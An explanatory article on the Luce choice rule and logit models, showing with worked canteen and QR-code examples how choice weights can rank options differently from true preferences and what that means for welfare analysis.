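# Luce choice probabilities when choice weights and preferences rank options differently

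## Choice weights, choice probabilities and preference rankings

The Luce rule is a formula that economists, psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe choices that vary from one occasion to the next. It assigns each option a positive number, called the choice weight, and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the rule in *Individual Choice Behavior* in 1959. Analysts often take the order of the weights as the person's order of preference, and then use it to judge what would make the person better off. This assumes that the person prefers options with higher weights, which the formula does not imply and which can be false.

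The simplest theories of choice assume that a person who faces the same menu twice (a menu is the set of options available on one occasion) picks the same thing twice. People often do not. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, cite an experiment in which 11 of 12 subjects chose differently when the same menu came round again. Theories of stochastic choice therefore describe behaviour with probabilities. Write p(x, A) for the probability that a person chooses option x from menu A, which one can think of as the share of occasions on which the person would take x if A came up again and again. With w(x) for the weight of x, the Luce rule is

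p(x, A) = w(x) / (sum of the weights of all options in A).

Suppose a canteen offers soup, salad and pie, and one customer's choice weights for them are 6, 3 and 1. The weights total 10, so she takes soup on 60% of days, salad on 30% and pie on 10%. On a day without pie, the total falls to 9, and her chances become 6/9 for soup and 3/9 for salad, or about 67% and 33%. She is twice as likely to take soup as salad whether or not pie is available.

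The formula has several names. In *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out that every logistic regression on choice data assumes it, that game theorists use it in a standard model of players who make mistakes, and that neuroscientists fit it to data as the "softmax function". Doubt about how to interpret the weights therefore affects much applied work.

### From two axioms to a set of weights

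Luce started from two conditions on the choice probabilities, not from weights. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states them as follows.

- Positivity: in every menu of two options, each option has a probability above zero.
- The Choice Axiom: if B is a smaller menu inside A, and x is in B, then p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A), where p(B, A) is the probability that the choice from A lands somewhere in B.

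In the canteen, the customer has a 0.9 chance of taking either soup or salad from the full menu, and a 2/3 chance of taking soup when only those two are on offer. The product is 0.6, which equals her chance of taking soup from the full menu.

The weights follow in a few lines. Take any two options x and y in a menu A, and let B be the pair {x, y}. The Choice Axiom gives

p(x, A) = p(x, B) × p(B, A) and p(y, A) = p(y, B) × p(B, A).

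Divide the first equation by the second. The common factor p(B, A) cancels, and the odds of x against y in the large menu turn out to equal their odds in the pair. (The division is safe. If y had probability zero in A, the axiom applied to y and any other option z, together with Positivity, would force z to zero as well, and the probabilities in A could not add up to one.)

One option, r, serves as the reference and has weight w(r) = 1. The weight of every other option x is the odds of x against r when only those two are available. In any menu A that contains r, each option x then has probability w(x) × p(r, A). These probabilities add up to one, so p(r, A) must be 1 divided by the total weight of the options in A, and p(x, A) is w(x) divided by that total, which is the Luce rule. If a menu lacks r, adding it doesn't change the odds among the other options, so the same weights still work.

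The customer chooses soup over pie at odds of 6 to 1 and salad over pie at odds of 3 to 1. If pie's weight is set to 1, soup's weight is 6 and salad's is 3. From these weights, an observer who has never seen her choose between soup and salad can predict that she will choose soup at odds of 2 to 1. If she doesn't, the Luce rule is wrong for her.

The choice of yardstick was arbitrary. With salad as the yardstick, the weights would have been 2, 1 and 1/3, and every probability would have been the same, because a common factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. The odds fix every ratio between the weights, so the weights are unique up to a common factor. A weight of 6 therefore has meaning only relative to the other weights, for example as twice the weight of salad. The order of the weights is the same whichever option is the yardstick.

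Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that an analyst can compare the weights of two options only if a chain of overlapping menus links them. In one of their examples, the data cover the menus {a, b}, {c, d} and {c, d, e}. The analyst can compare a with b, and c, d and e with one another, but cannot determine whether a has more weight than c, however much data is collected from those menus.

Together with the Choice Axiom, Positivity gives every option in every menu some chance of being chosen, even an option that no sensible person would take. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find this too restrictive. They drop Positivity and derive a model in which the person first screens the menu and then chooses by weight among the options that are left.

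### Constant odds and the duplicate-option objection

The derivation relied on the odds between two options being the same in every menu that contains both. This property is called independence from irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. Luce thought highly of it, and in a 1977 retrospective quoted by Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, he described the Choice Axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality". Rationality here means consistency between menus. A customer who takes soup twice as often as salad, whatever else is on the counter, meets this standard even if the soup is bad for her.

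IIA also implies that adding an option to a menu reduces the probability of every existing option by the same proportion. When pie joins soup and salad, soup drops from 66.7% to 60% and salad from 33.3% to 30%. Each loses one tenth of its earlier probability, and this fraction equals pie's probability in the new menu. Adding an option never raises the probability of an existing one, a property known as regularity.

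The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the Luce rule in his 1960 review of Luce's book. According to *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024), his example was a choice between a recording of a Debussy quartet and one of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, to which the shop then adds a recording of the same symphony under another conductor. Later writers replaced the recordings with vehicles. Suppose a traveller chooses between a car and a blue bus, and an otherwise identical red bus is added. The bus trips should split between the two colours, and the number of car trips should stay the same. Under the Luce rule, the number of car trips must fall too.

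Gul and colleagues give a numerical example with a train and three buses of different colours. Each bus is chosen over the train 60% of the time when only those two are available. When all four are available, each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the train 40%. The odds of choosing a given bus over the train therefore fall from 3 to 2 to 1 to 2. Weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train fit the pairs, but they give the train only 2/11 (about 18%) of choices from the full menu. No weights fit both the pairs and the full menu. They solve this by having the traveller choose first between attributes ("bus" with weight 3, "train" with weight 2) and then among the options with the chosen attribute, which gives each bus the required 3/5 × 1/3 = 20%.

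The strength of the objection depends on how unevenly options are duplicated. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, imagines a person choosing among coffee, tea and milk, and then among k identical cups of coffee, k of tea and k glasses of milk. It seems reasonable that the total probability of choosing coffee should stay the same, and under the Luce rule it does. The problem arises when only one kind of option is duplicated.

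Debreu's objection is about whether a person's choices have Luce weights at all. The traveller's choices have none, so there is no weight order that could be mistaken for a preference ranking. The difficulty with welfare judgements is separate and arises for people whose odds are exactly constant. Their weights exist and an analyst can estimate them well, but it is still an open question what the weights measure.

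### The logit form and the assumption inside it

In most applied work the weights appear in a particular dress:

w(x) = exp(u(x)/λ),

where u(x) is the utility of option x and λ, the noise parameter, is a positive number that sets how weakly choice responds to differences in utility. This is the logit or softmax form. Give soup, salad and pie utilities of 2, 1 and 0. With λ at 0.5 the customer takes them about 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. With λ at 10 the shares are roughly 37%, 33% and 30%, which is not far from picking at random. But soup comes first and pie last at every value of λ, because the exponential function always gives the larger number to the larger utility.

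A set of choice data fits the logit form exactly when it fits the Luce rule, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm note. The weights are positive, so an analyst can always take their logarithms, multiply by λ and call the result u. If "utility" is only a name for this rescaled logarithm, then the claim that options with more weight have more utility is true by definition. The claim becomes a substantive assumption when u stands for how good the option is for the chooser. That assumption doesn't follow from Luce's axioms, which concern only probabilities.

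The usual defence of the logit form is an account of where the randomness in choices comes from, which also shows where the assumption enters. It goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each option makes an impression on the chooser, made up of a fixed value and a random disturbance, and that the chooser picks the option with the largest impression at that moment. Economists call this a random-utility model. Thurstone assumed that the disturbances were normally distributed, which gives choice probabilities very close to Luce's for pairs. According to Yellott, Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley later found that the double exponential distribution, which has a single hump and a longer tail to the right, gives Luce's probabilities exactly for menus of any size. Yellott then proved that, when the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, no other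 distribution does so for menus of three as well as pairs, although others do for pairs alone.

In that story every option's disturbance follows the same distribution. The option with the highest fixed value starts ahead, and since luck treats all options equally, it also wins most often. Equal luck is the whole source of the match between weight and utility. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, use a more general version in which each option's disturbance has its own average, α(x), an initial bias for or against the option that has nothing to do with its utility. The weight is then

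w(x) = exp(u(x)/λ + α(x)).

Suppose a customer's utility is 2 for salad and 1 for soup, λ is 1, and only soup has an initial bias, which is 2. The exponent is then 3 for soup and 2 for salad, so she chooses soup nearly three times as often as salad, even though salad is better for her. Her choices satisfy Positivity, the Choice Axiom and IIA. An analyst who fits the plain logit form to them will get a perfect fit and report that soup has the higher utility.

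### Three orders of the same options

An observer can find the order of choice frequencies directly, by counting how often the person chose each option from the menus she happened to face. Under the Luce rule, this order matches the order of the weights within a single menu, given enough observations. The two orders can differ when counts are pooled over different menus. Suppose the canteen customer, whose weights are 6 for soup, 3 for salad and 1 for pie, chooses between salad and pie on 60 days and between soup and salad on 30. On average, she takes salad 45 times and pie 15 times in the first period, then soup 20 times and salad 10 times in the second. Salad leads soup by 55 to 20 in total, although soup has twice the weight, because the canteen served salad on all 90 days and soup on only 30.

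The weight order corrects for this because it is based on odds between options that were available together. It is evidence of how strongly each option attracted the person under the conditions in which she chose. An option may attract her because of its quality, its position on the counter, or her habits, and the weight combines all such influences in a single number.

Authors interpret the choice weight in different ways. Gordon Becker and Morris DeGroot called it "strict utility" and defined it in *Probabilities of Choices Among Very Similar Objects* (1974), an experimental study that Debreu's review had prompted. Gul and colleagues interpret it as "a measure of desirability". By their definition, a person stochastically prefers s to t if she is more likely to choose s from a menu than she would be to choose t if t replaced s. Because this defines preference by choice frequencies, the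 weights necessarily represent the preference. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) takes the weight as a rough measure of utility in the absence of framing, and gives each option a second number for the effect of how it is presented. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use a separate utility function to determine which options are best, and use the weights only to break ties among those. They suggest that the weights may reflect past experience and mental associations that have no place in a rational assessment of the options. Each interpretation is a legitimate way to set up a model, but they cannot all be correct for the same person.

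The preference ranking orders the options by true utility u, or how good they are for the chooser, and welfare judgements require this ranking. In *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025), the weights determine how often each option is chosen, while a separate preference order determines how good the results are. A person does better when, for any given option, a larger share of her choices goes to options at least as good as that one.

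Luce probabilities alone give no indication of the preference ranking, as a result in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) shows. Suppose an analyst ranks the options in a menu of three or more, removes one option, puts it back, and notes what proportion of its probability the lowest-ranked of the others loses. The analyst does this for each option in turn and adds up the losses. For the canteen customer, the lowest-ranked of the others loses 60% of its probability when soup returns, 30% when salad returns and 10% when pie returns, which makes 100%. The total is 100% under any ranking, because under the Luce rule all the other options lose the same proportion, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst ranks lowest. The total therefore can't show which ranking is the customer's. Conversely, the paper proves that if the total is 100% in every such menu under every ranking, the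 choices follow the Luce rule. To get from the weights to the preference ranking, an analyst needs either another kind of evidence or an assumption that links the two.

The simplest such assumption is that the orders coincide. Leaving ties aside, weights are aligned when, for every pair of options, w(x) is greater than w(y) exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). They are misaligned when the worse option has more weight in at least one pair. Multiplying all the weights by a common factor does not affect alignment. Alignment depends only on order, so weights of 100, 99 and 1 can be aligned even though the person chooses her second-best option almost half the time. The canteen customer's weights of 6, 3 and 1 are aligned if soup is best for her and pie worst. If salad is better for her than soup, the same weights are misaligned. Her choice probabilities stay the same in every menu, but she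 gets her best lunch on 30% of days instead of 60%.

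## What happens when the weights rank options differently from the preference

Suppose a person's true utilities for options a, b and c are 3, 2 and 1, and her choice weights are 2, 5 and 1. The weights add up to 8, so she chooses a 25% of the time, b 62.5% and c 12.5%. An analyst who treats the order of the weights as her preference ranking will report b, a, c, although her true ranking is a, b, c.

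Her expected utility, which is the average utility of the options she ends up with, is

0.25 × 3 + 0.625 × 2 + 0.125 × 1 = 2.125.

Someone who always took the best option would get a utility of 3. Part of the gap comes from randomness, and would be there even if her weights were in the right order. If her weights were 5, 2 and 1 instead, her choices would be exactly as random as before, with one option at 62.5%, one at 25% and one at 12.5%, but a would be the most likely choice and her expected utility would be 2.5. So randomness lowers her expected utility by 0.5, and misordering lowers it by another 0.375.

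When two options swap weights, expected utility changes by the difference in their utilities times the difference in their weights, divided by the total weight. Here that is 1 × 3 / 8, or 0.375. A person who misorders two options of nearly equal utility therefore loses almost no expected utility, however often she chooses the worse one.

Someone who acts on the ranking given by the weights, rather than the preference, can make things worse. Suppose a canteen manager has room for only one dish, wants to please this customer, and keeps b because it has the highest weight. She now gets 2 every day, which is less than the 2.125 she averaged when choosing among all three dishes. If he had kept a, she would get 3.

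Inferences like the manager's are routine. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) observes that economists nearly always treat the preferences they infer from choices as normative preferences, meaning the person's true interests. According to Ke's *Rational expectation of mistakes and a measure of error-proneness* (2018), economists using the Luce rule usually estimate the weights from data and then set u(x) equal to λ log w(x).

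### When choosing by weight is worse than picking at random

A short formula shows how much a person's weights help or hurt her. Under the Luce rule, expected utility is the sum of w(x)u(x) over the menu, divided by the sum of w(x). The covariance of u and w, written cov(u, w), is the average of the products w(x)u(x) minus the product of the two averages. With n options, the sum of the products is therefore n × (average utility × average weight + cov(u, w)), and the sum of the weights is n × average weight. Divide one by the other:

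expected utility = average utility + cov(u, w) / average weight.

The average utility is what she would expect if she chose each option with equal probability. The other term, the covariance divided by the average weight, is how much her weights raise or lower this. In the example, the average utility is 2 and the average weight is 8/3. The covariance is 1/3 for the misaligned weights and 4/3 for the aligned ones, so her expected utility is 2 + 0.125 = 2.125 with the misaligned weights and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 with the aligned ones.

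The covariance can also be computed by multiplying the difference in utility by the difference in weight for each pair of options, adding up the products and dividing by n². If the weights are aligned, the better option in each pair also has more weight, so no product is negative. Choosing with aligned weights is therefore never worse than picking at random, in any menu. A misaligned pair contributes a negative product. For the weights 2, 5 and 1, the pair a and b contributes −3, a and c contribute 2, and b and c contribute 4. These add up to 3, so the covariance is 3/9, or 1/3. This person still does better than a random pick because she mostly avoids c.

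Three of the six ways to assign the same weights to the options fall short of it. All six are equally random and differ only in which option gets which weight.

| Weights of a, b, c | Ranking inferred from the weights | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | a, b, c | 2.5 |
| 5, 1, 2 | a, c, b | 2.375 |
| 2, 5, 1 | b, a, c | 2.125 |
| 1, 5, 2 | b, c, a | 1.875 |
| 2, 1, 5 | c, a, b | 1.625 |
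| 1, 2, 5 | c, b, a | 1.5 |

Even the person with weights 2, 5 and 1 does worse than chance on some menus. When only a and b are available, she chooses a with probability 2/7, and her expected utility is about 2.29, compared with 2.5 if she tossed a coin. Anyone with misaligned weights likewise does worse than chance when choosing between two options that her weights rank in the opposite order from her preference. So, leaving ties aside, weights are aligned exactly when they do at least as well as a random pick on every menu.

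### More data, same wrong answer

An analyst can also get a ranking wrong by chance when the sample is small. Unlike ranking bias, this error goes away with more data.

Suppose the analyst sees only choices between a and b, and ranks the option the person chooses more often first. If her weights are aligned with her preference, at 5 for a and 2 for b, he gets the order right 71% of the time after one observed choice, 80% after three and 86% after five. If the weights are swapped, those chances fall to 29%, 20% and 14%, and after 101 choices he has well under a one in 10,000 chance of being right. More observations give him a more precise estimate of her odds of choosing each option, which makes him more confident in the wrong ranking.

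Showing her new menus doesn't help him either. Under the Luce rule, her odds of choosing b over a are 5 to 2 in every menu that contains both, so her choices from new menus give him the same misleading evidence.

(More data don't make the person any less random, of course. They remove the analyst's sampling error. The 0.5 that she loses through her own inconsistency stays lost.)

### Why no amount of Luce data reveals the bias

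Could a cleverer analysis of the same choices expose the misordering? It could not, and the proof takes a few lines. Recall the formula that splits a weight into utility and an initial bias, w(x) = exp(u(x)/λ + α(x)). Pick any ranking of the options. Pick any utilities u that put the options in that order, and any positive λ. Then, for every option, set

α(x) = log w(x) − u(x)/λ.

Substituting this into the formula cancels u and leaves w(x). The choice probabilities in every menu are therefore unchanged, and IIA still holds. Every possible data set is as likely as before, so no statistical test can favour one ranking over another.

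An analyst can infer the sum of u(x)/λ and α(x) for each option from choices, up to a common constant, but not the two terms separately. Suppose λ is 1 and the weights are 2, 5 and 1. The true utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit these weights if the initial biases are about −2.31, −0.39 and −1. The reverse ranking, with utilities of 1, 2 and 3, fits them equally well if the biases are about −0.31, −0.39 and −3. If there are no biases, the utilities are the logarithms of the weights, and b is best.

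The weights can still be evidence about the preference. In the example, a can be better than b only if something other than utility multiplies b's odds against a by more than 2.5. An analyst with good reason to think that no such influence is that strong can conclude that b is better, but that reason can't come from the Luce data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity is not enough reason to prefer the explanation without biases. Machine learning researchers study this problem because they want AI systems to work out what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function, which is what she wants, and a "planner", which is whatever turns her wants into behaviour, biases included. Any reward function fits any behaviour, since some planner produces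 that behaviour regardless of the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, a machine that acts on her behalf can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

They then argue that simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, doesn't narrow down the explanations enough, because some absurd ones are among the shortest. One is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In Luce terms, that means constant utility with the whole log weight in α, which is about as simple as no bias with the whole log weight in u. Another is that she is perfectly bad at getting what she wants, so she wants the opposite of what her behaviour suggests. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one, but it is enough to show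 that simplicity alone doesn't single out "no bias".

The problem also arises in models other than the Luce rule. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) treats it as well known that several models of imperfectly rational choice fit the same data in more than one way, even when the analyst has seen choices from every possible menu. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) discusses people who don't know how good the options are and have to spend time or effort to find out. With the standard measure of information cost, such a person's choice probabilities are those of a logit in which each option's payoff is shifted by the logarithm of how often she would choose that option on average, across all the situations she thinks she might be in. An analyst who sees her choices in only one situation can't distinguish her from a fully informed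 person whose utilities are the shifted payoffs.

Other kinds of variation can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choices. In *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) show what an analyst needs to separate payoffs from prior beliefs in models of this kind. They find that he can identify the model with enough structure and variables known to change one component without changing the others, but can learn very little without them. When people also differ in ways he can't observe, he can recover their beliefs only by assuming that those beliefs are not too far from the truth.

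Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, go further and argue that choices alone can't reveal welfare even if people are perfectly rational. Their extreme example is a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death. Her choices are consistent with her being happiest if death were her only option, because an observer sees what she picks from each menu but not how she feels about the menu itself. Everyone rightly dismisses this possibility, but they do so from common sense about people rather than from her choices.

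Kőszegi and Rabin are optimistic that a modest outside assumption can help reveal what people like, even when they make mistakes. Suppose someone betting on coin flips has just seen three heads. She takes a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and with no earlier flips she picks the bet whose prizes add up to more. If she cares only about the money, these choices show that she thinks a run of one side makes the other more likely. Now suppose the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and takes one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. Since she expects tails, she must prefer the oranges. An analyst who knows about her mistake can therefore use it to work out what she likes. But her choices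 alone can't establish that she cares only about the money, since she might just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads.

### Two ways to value a menu

People want different things on different days, so someone who takes b most of the time may be getting what she wants most of the time. If so, it was wrong to count every choice of b or c in the example as a loss.

On the taste-shock reading, the random disturbance in her evaluation of an option is part of how good the option is for her on that occasion. On the mistake reading, it is an error, and the option is worth u(x) whatever she thought of it. Ke points out that the two readings appear to predict identical behaviour when people choose once from a fixed menu. However, they call for different measures of welfare.

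If choices vary because tastes change, a menu is worth the average utility of the option that is best on each occasion. When λ is 1, the value of x on each occasion is log w(x) plus a disturbance. We assume that the disturbances are independent and follow the double exponential distribution behind the Luce rule, so the chance that a disturbance stays below t is exp(−exp(−t)). The best option's value stays below t only if every option's value does. Multiplying the chances for all the options' values gives exp(−W exp(−t)), where W is the sum of the weights in the menu. This is the distribution of a single disturbance shifted up by log W. The average value of the best option is therefore log W plus a constant, about 0.577, which is the same for every menu and can be ignored. For other values of λ, the result is multiplied by λ. Economists call this measure the log-sum.

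In the example, the log-sum is log 8, about 2.08, whether the weights are 2, 5 and 1 or 5, 2 and 1. The misordering lowers expected utility by 0.375 but doesn't change the log-sum, because the formula doesn't include true utility. Someone who believes in taste shocks won't see this as a defect. On that view, everything that moves the chooser's decisions is part of what she wants, so b is best for her on most days and she isn't misordering anything.

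A fourth option, d, has a true utility of 0 and a weight of 8, perhaps because it is badly made but very well advertised. Adding it brings the total weight to 16, so she chooses d half the time.

| Measure | Weights of a, b, c | Before adding d | After adding d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum | 2, 5, 1 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Log-sum | 5, 2, 1 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Expected true utility | 2, 5, 1 | 2.125 | 1.0625 |
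| Expected true utility | 5, 2, 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

Adding d raises the log-sum but halves expected true utility. The fall is exactly half because d's utility is 0. If every utility were 10 higher, the fall would be the same size but a much smaller fraction. The log-sum always rises when a menu grows. *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* (McFadden, 2017) shows that if incomes and existing products don't change, the gain from new products depends on the share of choices that the old ones keep. For this customer the old options keep half, so the gain is −log(0.5), about 0.69. The more choices a new option captures, the more it raises the log-sum, whether it wins them by quality or by advertising.

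A result in Fosgerau and colleagues shows why randomness affects the two measures so differently. The log-sum equals the average of log w(x) over her choices plus the entropy of her choice probabilities, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. In the original example, the two parts are about 1.18 and 0.90. Under the taste-shock reading, the 0.90 is a real benefit she gets from being able to suit her choice to the day. Expected true utility has no entropy term, so it doesn't increase just because her choices are more spread out.

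McFadden distinguishes decision utility, which determines what people choose, from experienced utility, which is what they get out of it. He obtains experienced utility by adding a correction to decision utility. An intermediate possibility is that her day-to-day disturbances are genuine changes of taste but her initial biases are not. The correction then makes her experienced utility the average of u(x) − λ log w(x) over her choices. With λ at 1, this is about 3.03 for the misaligned weights and 3.40 for the aligned ones, again a difference of 0.375. Adding d to the misaligned menu lowers her welfare from 3.03 to 2.21. So one can accept that her tastes change from day to day and still think that misaligned weights lower her welfare by just as much, provided the initial bias doesn't count as part of what is good for her.

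### Changing tastes or mistakes

The taste-shock reading works best when the chooser knows things that the analyst doesn't. The canteen customer who has soup on cold days and salad on warm ones is making no mistake, but her choices will look random to an observer who doesn't record the weather. The log-sum is also practical, because analysts can compute it from market data and express it in money. McFadden thinks that decision utility is arguably the right standard when people are fully informed and can insure themselves against the risks they face. They can then make their own choices and live with the results, whereas promising to compensate them for bad outcomes may make them less careful.

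Even so, the reading depends on assumptions beyond the choices themselves. McFadden simulates a fall in the price of a tablet computer from $110 to $90. When taste shocks are very large, the average gain per consumer is close to $10 under all his assumptions about how long shocks last. But people who already bought at $110 gain about $20 each if everyone's shocks persist after the price change. They lose about $9 each if the shock to the tablet's appeal is redrawn while the shock to the appeal of not buying stays the same.

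The best evidence for the mistake reading is that people revise their own choices when given the chance. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) paid subjects to report which axioms, or rules of consistent choice, they wanted their decisions to follow. The subjects then chose between lotteries and could reconsider choices that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Some may have wanted to look consistent to the experimenters, but it is hard to see why someone whose tastes had merely changed would go back and correct herself.

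Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment in which long-term heroin addicts priced a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a fix offered significantly less than those who were craving one, although the dose and its timing were the same for both groups. Their current craving was a poor guide to how much they would want the dose later. False advertising is a more everyday case. Train (2015), in *Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ*, shows how to calculate what consumers lose when a product differs from what they expected.

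Ke points out that expected true utility can fall when every option in a menu improves. Suppose a person with aligned weights and λ at 1 chooses between options worth 2 and −8. She almost never picks the bad one, so her expected true utility is very nearly 2. If the options improve to 2.1 and 1, she confuses them often enough that it falls to about 1.83. This is odd but not contradictory, because people do find it easier to avoid a terrible option than a mediocre one.

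Most real choices probably involve both changing tastes and mistakes. McFadden advises using experienced utility when people are poorly informed or can't protect their own interests, and he admits that economists have no accepted general theory of welfare for people whose anticipated and realised tastes differ.

One way to learn which reading fits a person is to let her choose between menus. If her tastes vary, she should welcome the addition of d, or at worst not mind it. If she makes mistakes and knows it, she should want d removed, and might even pay for that. Ke uses menu choices in this way, in a model where people correctly predict their own errors. But a person who doesn't notice that she keeps choosing d by mistake has no reason to avoid the menu that contains it, so her choice of menu will look just like that of someone who enjoys the variety.

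## Initial biases and limited deliberation as a source of misaligned weights

An initial bias can come from anything other than an option's utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues have in mind biases that arise because people often have to choose before they have worked out how good the options are for them, so they rely on memory, habit and whatever they notice immediately. A worse option can then have more weight than a better one, even though the person's tastes are stable and every extra second of thought moves her towards the better option.

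### How the weights change with time

In this model somebody or something else sets a deadline of t seconds, and the person's choice weights at that deadline are

w(x) = exp(u(x)/λ(t) + α(x)).

Utility and initial bias are the same at every deadline t. Only the noise parameter changes, and it normally falls as t rises because information is easier to process with more time. At any one deadline, the decision maker follows the Luce rule exactly.

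Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate this with four QR codes, each a grid of 441 black and white squares. The chooser picks a code and gets one euro for every black square in it. The codes have 229, 242, 232 and 248 black squares, so the last is the best. She knows that she wants more money, but she can't tell by looking which code pays most. (Three research assistants had ten minutes to count the squares and came back with three different sets of totals.)

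With no time to deliberate, λ is infinite and the utility term vanishes. Her chance of choosing x is then exp(α(x)) divided by the sum of exp(α(y)) over all y in the menu. If she has no bias, she takes each of the four codes a quarter of the time. If she habitually takes the code at the top left, she will mostly take the 229-square code, which is the worst one.

With unlimited time, λ falls to zero. The odds that she chooses the best code over any other equal exp(utility gap/λ) times a fixed factor for the biases. As λ falls, the exponential term grows without limit and outweighs any bias, so in the limit she chooses the 248-square code every time. Biases would then affect her choice only if codes tied exactly for best.

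Most decisions fall in between. She might have time to check four random squares in each code, which tells her a little. In Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues' example, this leads her to choose the code with 232 squares, which costs her 16 euros.

Their everyday example is food shopping. A hurried shopper sees the price and brand, but the origin, preparation method and nutrition facts on the label take time to read. Her initial bias depends on what she notices without effort, while her utility depends on all of these attributes. The bias helps her if a familiar brand is a good guide to quality, but it may be a poor one.

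### When the worse option gets more weight

Suppose a is better than b. Option b has more weight when

u(b)/λ + α(b) > u(a)/λ + α(a),

and moving the terms around gives the reversal condition:

α(b) − α(a) > (u(a) − u(b))/λ.

The left side is the bias towards b, and the right side is the utility advantage of a divided by the noise parameter λ. With a utility gap of 1 and a bias gap of 0.5, the probability of choosing a is 44% when λ is 4, 50% when it is 2 and 62% when it is 1. The weights change order at λ = 2, the utility gap divided by the bias gap. If α(a) is at least as large as α(b), a has more weight at every deadline that leaves any time to think, so noise alone can't misalign the weights.

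In the earlier example, a, b and c had utilities of 3, 2 and 1 and biases of about −2.31, −0.39 and −1, with λ at 1. The results below keep these biases fixed while λ changes.

| Noise parameter | Chances of a, b, c | Ranking inferred from the weights | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no time) | 9%, 59%, 32% | b, c, a | 1.77 |
| 1 | 25%, 62.5%, 12.5% | b, a, c | 2.125 |
| 0.5 | 50%, 46%, 3% | a, b, c | 2.47 |
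| 0.25 | 89%, 11%, 0.1% | a, b, c | 2.89 |

Analysts who watched her at different deadlines would disagree about her preferences, and each would have data that fit the Luce rule perfectly. Her expected utility rises down the whole table, including the part where b still outweighs a. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a general version of this: if λ falls with time, her chance of getting an option above any given level of utility never goes down. It follows that a person whose choices improve with time may still have misaligned weights. (An analyst who sees several deadlines can use the change between them to estimate utility, under assumptions of its own.)

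Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether the noise parameter λ falls with time. In two food-choice experiments, people's choices matched their earlier stated preferences less well under more time pressure. But they also cite evidence that very slack deadlines can make choices worse, because people procrastinate or get distracted. The food experiments support a falling λ better than they support the reversals, since a person with no initial bias would also choose worse in a hurry.

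### How a brain might produce these probabilities

Nobody computes exponentials while grabbing a snack. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues therefore propose a simple procedure that leads to the same probabilities:

1. The person starts with some option as her provisional choice.
2. Another option comes to her attention, partly at random.
3. She compares the two, and the winner becomes her provisional choice.
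4. She repeats this until time runs out, and then takes whatever she is holding.

The comparisons follow the drift diffusion model, a standard account in neuroscience of how the brain decides between two options. Two groups of neurons fire at rates that reflect the values of the two options, plus noise. The difference between the rates accumulates until it reaches a threshold, β, in favour of one option, which ends the comparison. A higher threshold makes the comparison slower and more accurate. Without bias, the odds that a beats b are exp(β(u(a) − u(b))).

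Repeated comparisons turn these pairwise odds into Luce probabilities for the whole menu. Imagine a large crowd of identical people following the procedure, and write m(x) for the share of them holding x. The shares settle down when as many people switch from b to a as from a to b. If a holder of b is as likely to consider a as a holder of a is to consider b, this means

m(b) × (chance that a beats b) = m(a) × (chance that b beats a).

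The ratio m(a)/m(b) equals the odds that a beats b in a single comparison. Those odds don't depend on the rest of the menu, and the shares follow the logit form with λ = 1/β.

That argument needs many comparisons, and real deadlines may allow only a few. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues simulated choices among eight snacks with deadlines of 4 and 12 seconds, using thresholds of 0.849 and 1.442 based on an earlier snack-choice experiment with people. They ran each of four simulations 10,000 times. Each simulation averaged between 12 and 32 comparisons, but the choice frequencies were already indistinguishable from the logit probabilities. The procedure is therefore fast enough for these deadlines, though experiments would have to test whether people use it. None of the four simulations included an initial bias.

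An initial bias gives one option a head start, so that the running total begins partway to that option's threshold. In the long run, each option's weight is then exp(βu(x)) multiplied by a factor that depends on the head starts, which is the biased formula again. In one of the simulated menus, neighbouring snacks differ in utility by 1. With the estimated thresholds, the worse of two neighbours would have more weight if the initial odds favoured it by more than about 2.3 to 1 at the 4-second deadline, or 4.2 to 1 at the 12-second deadline.

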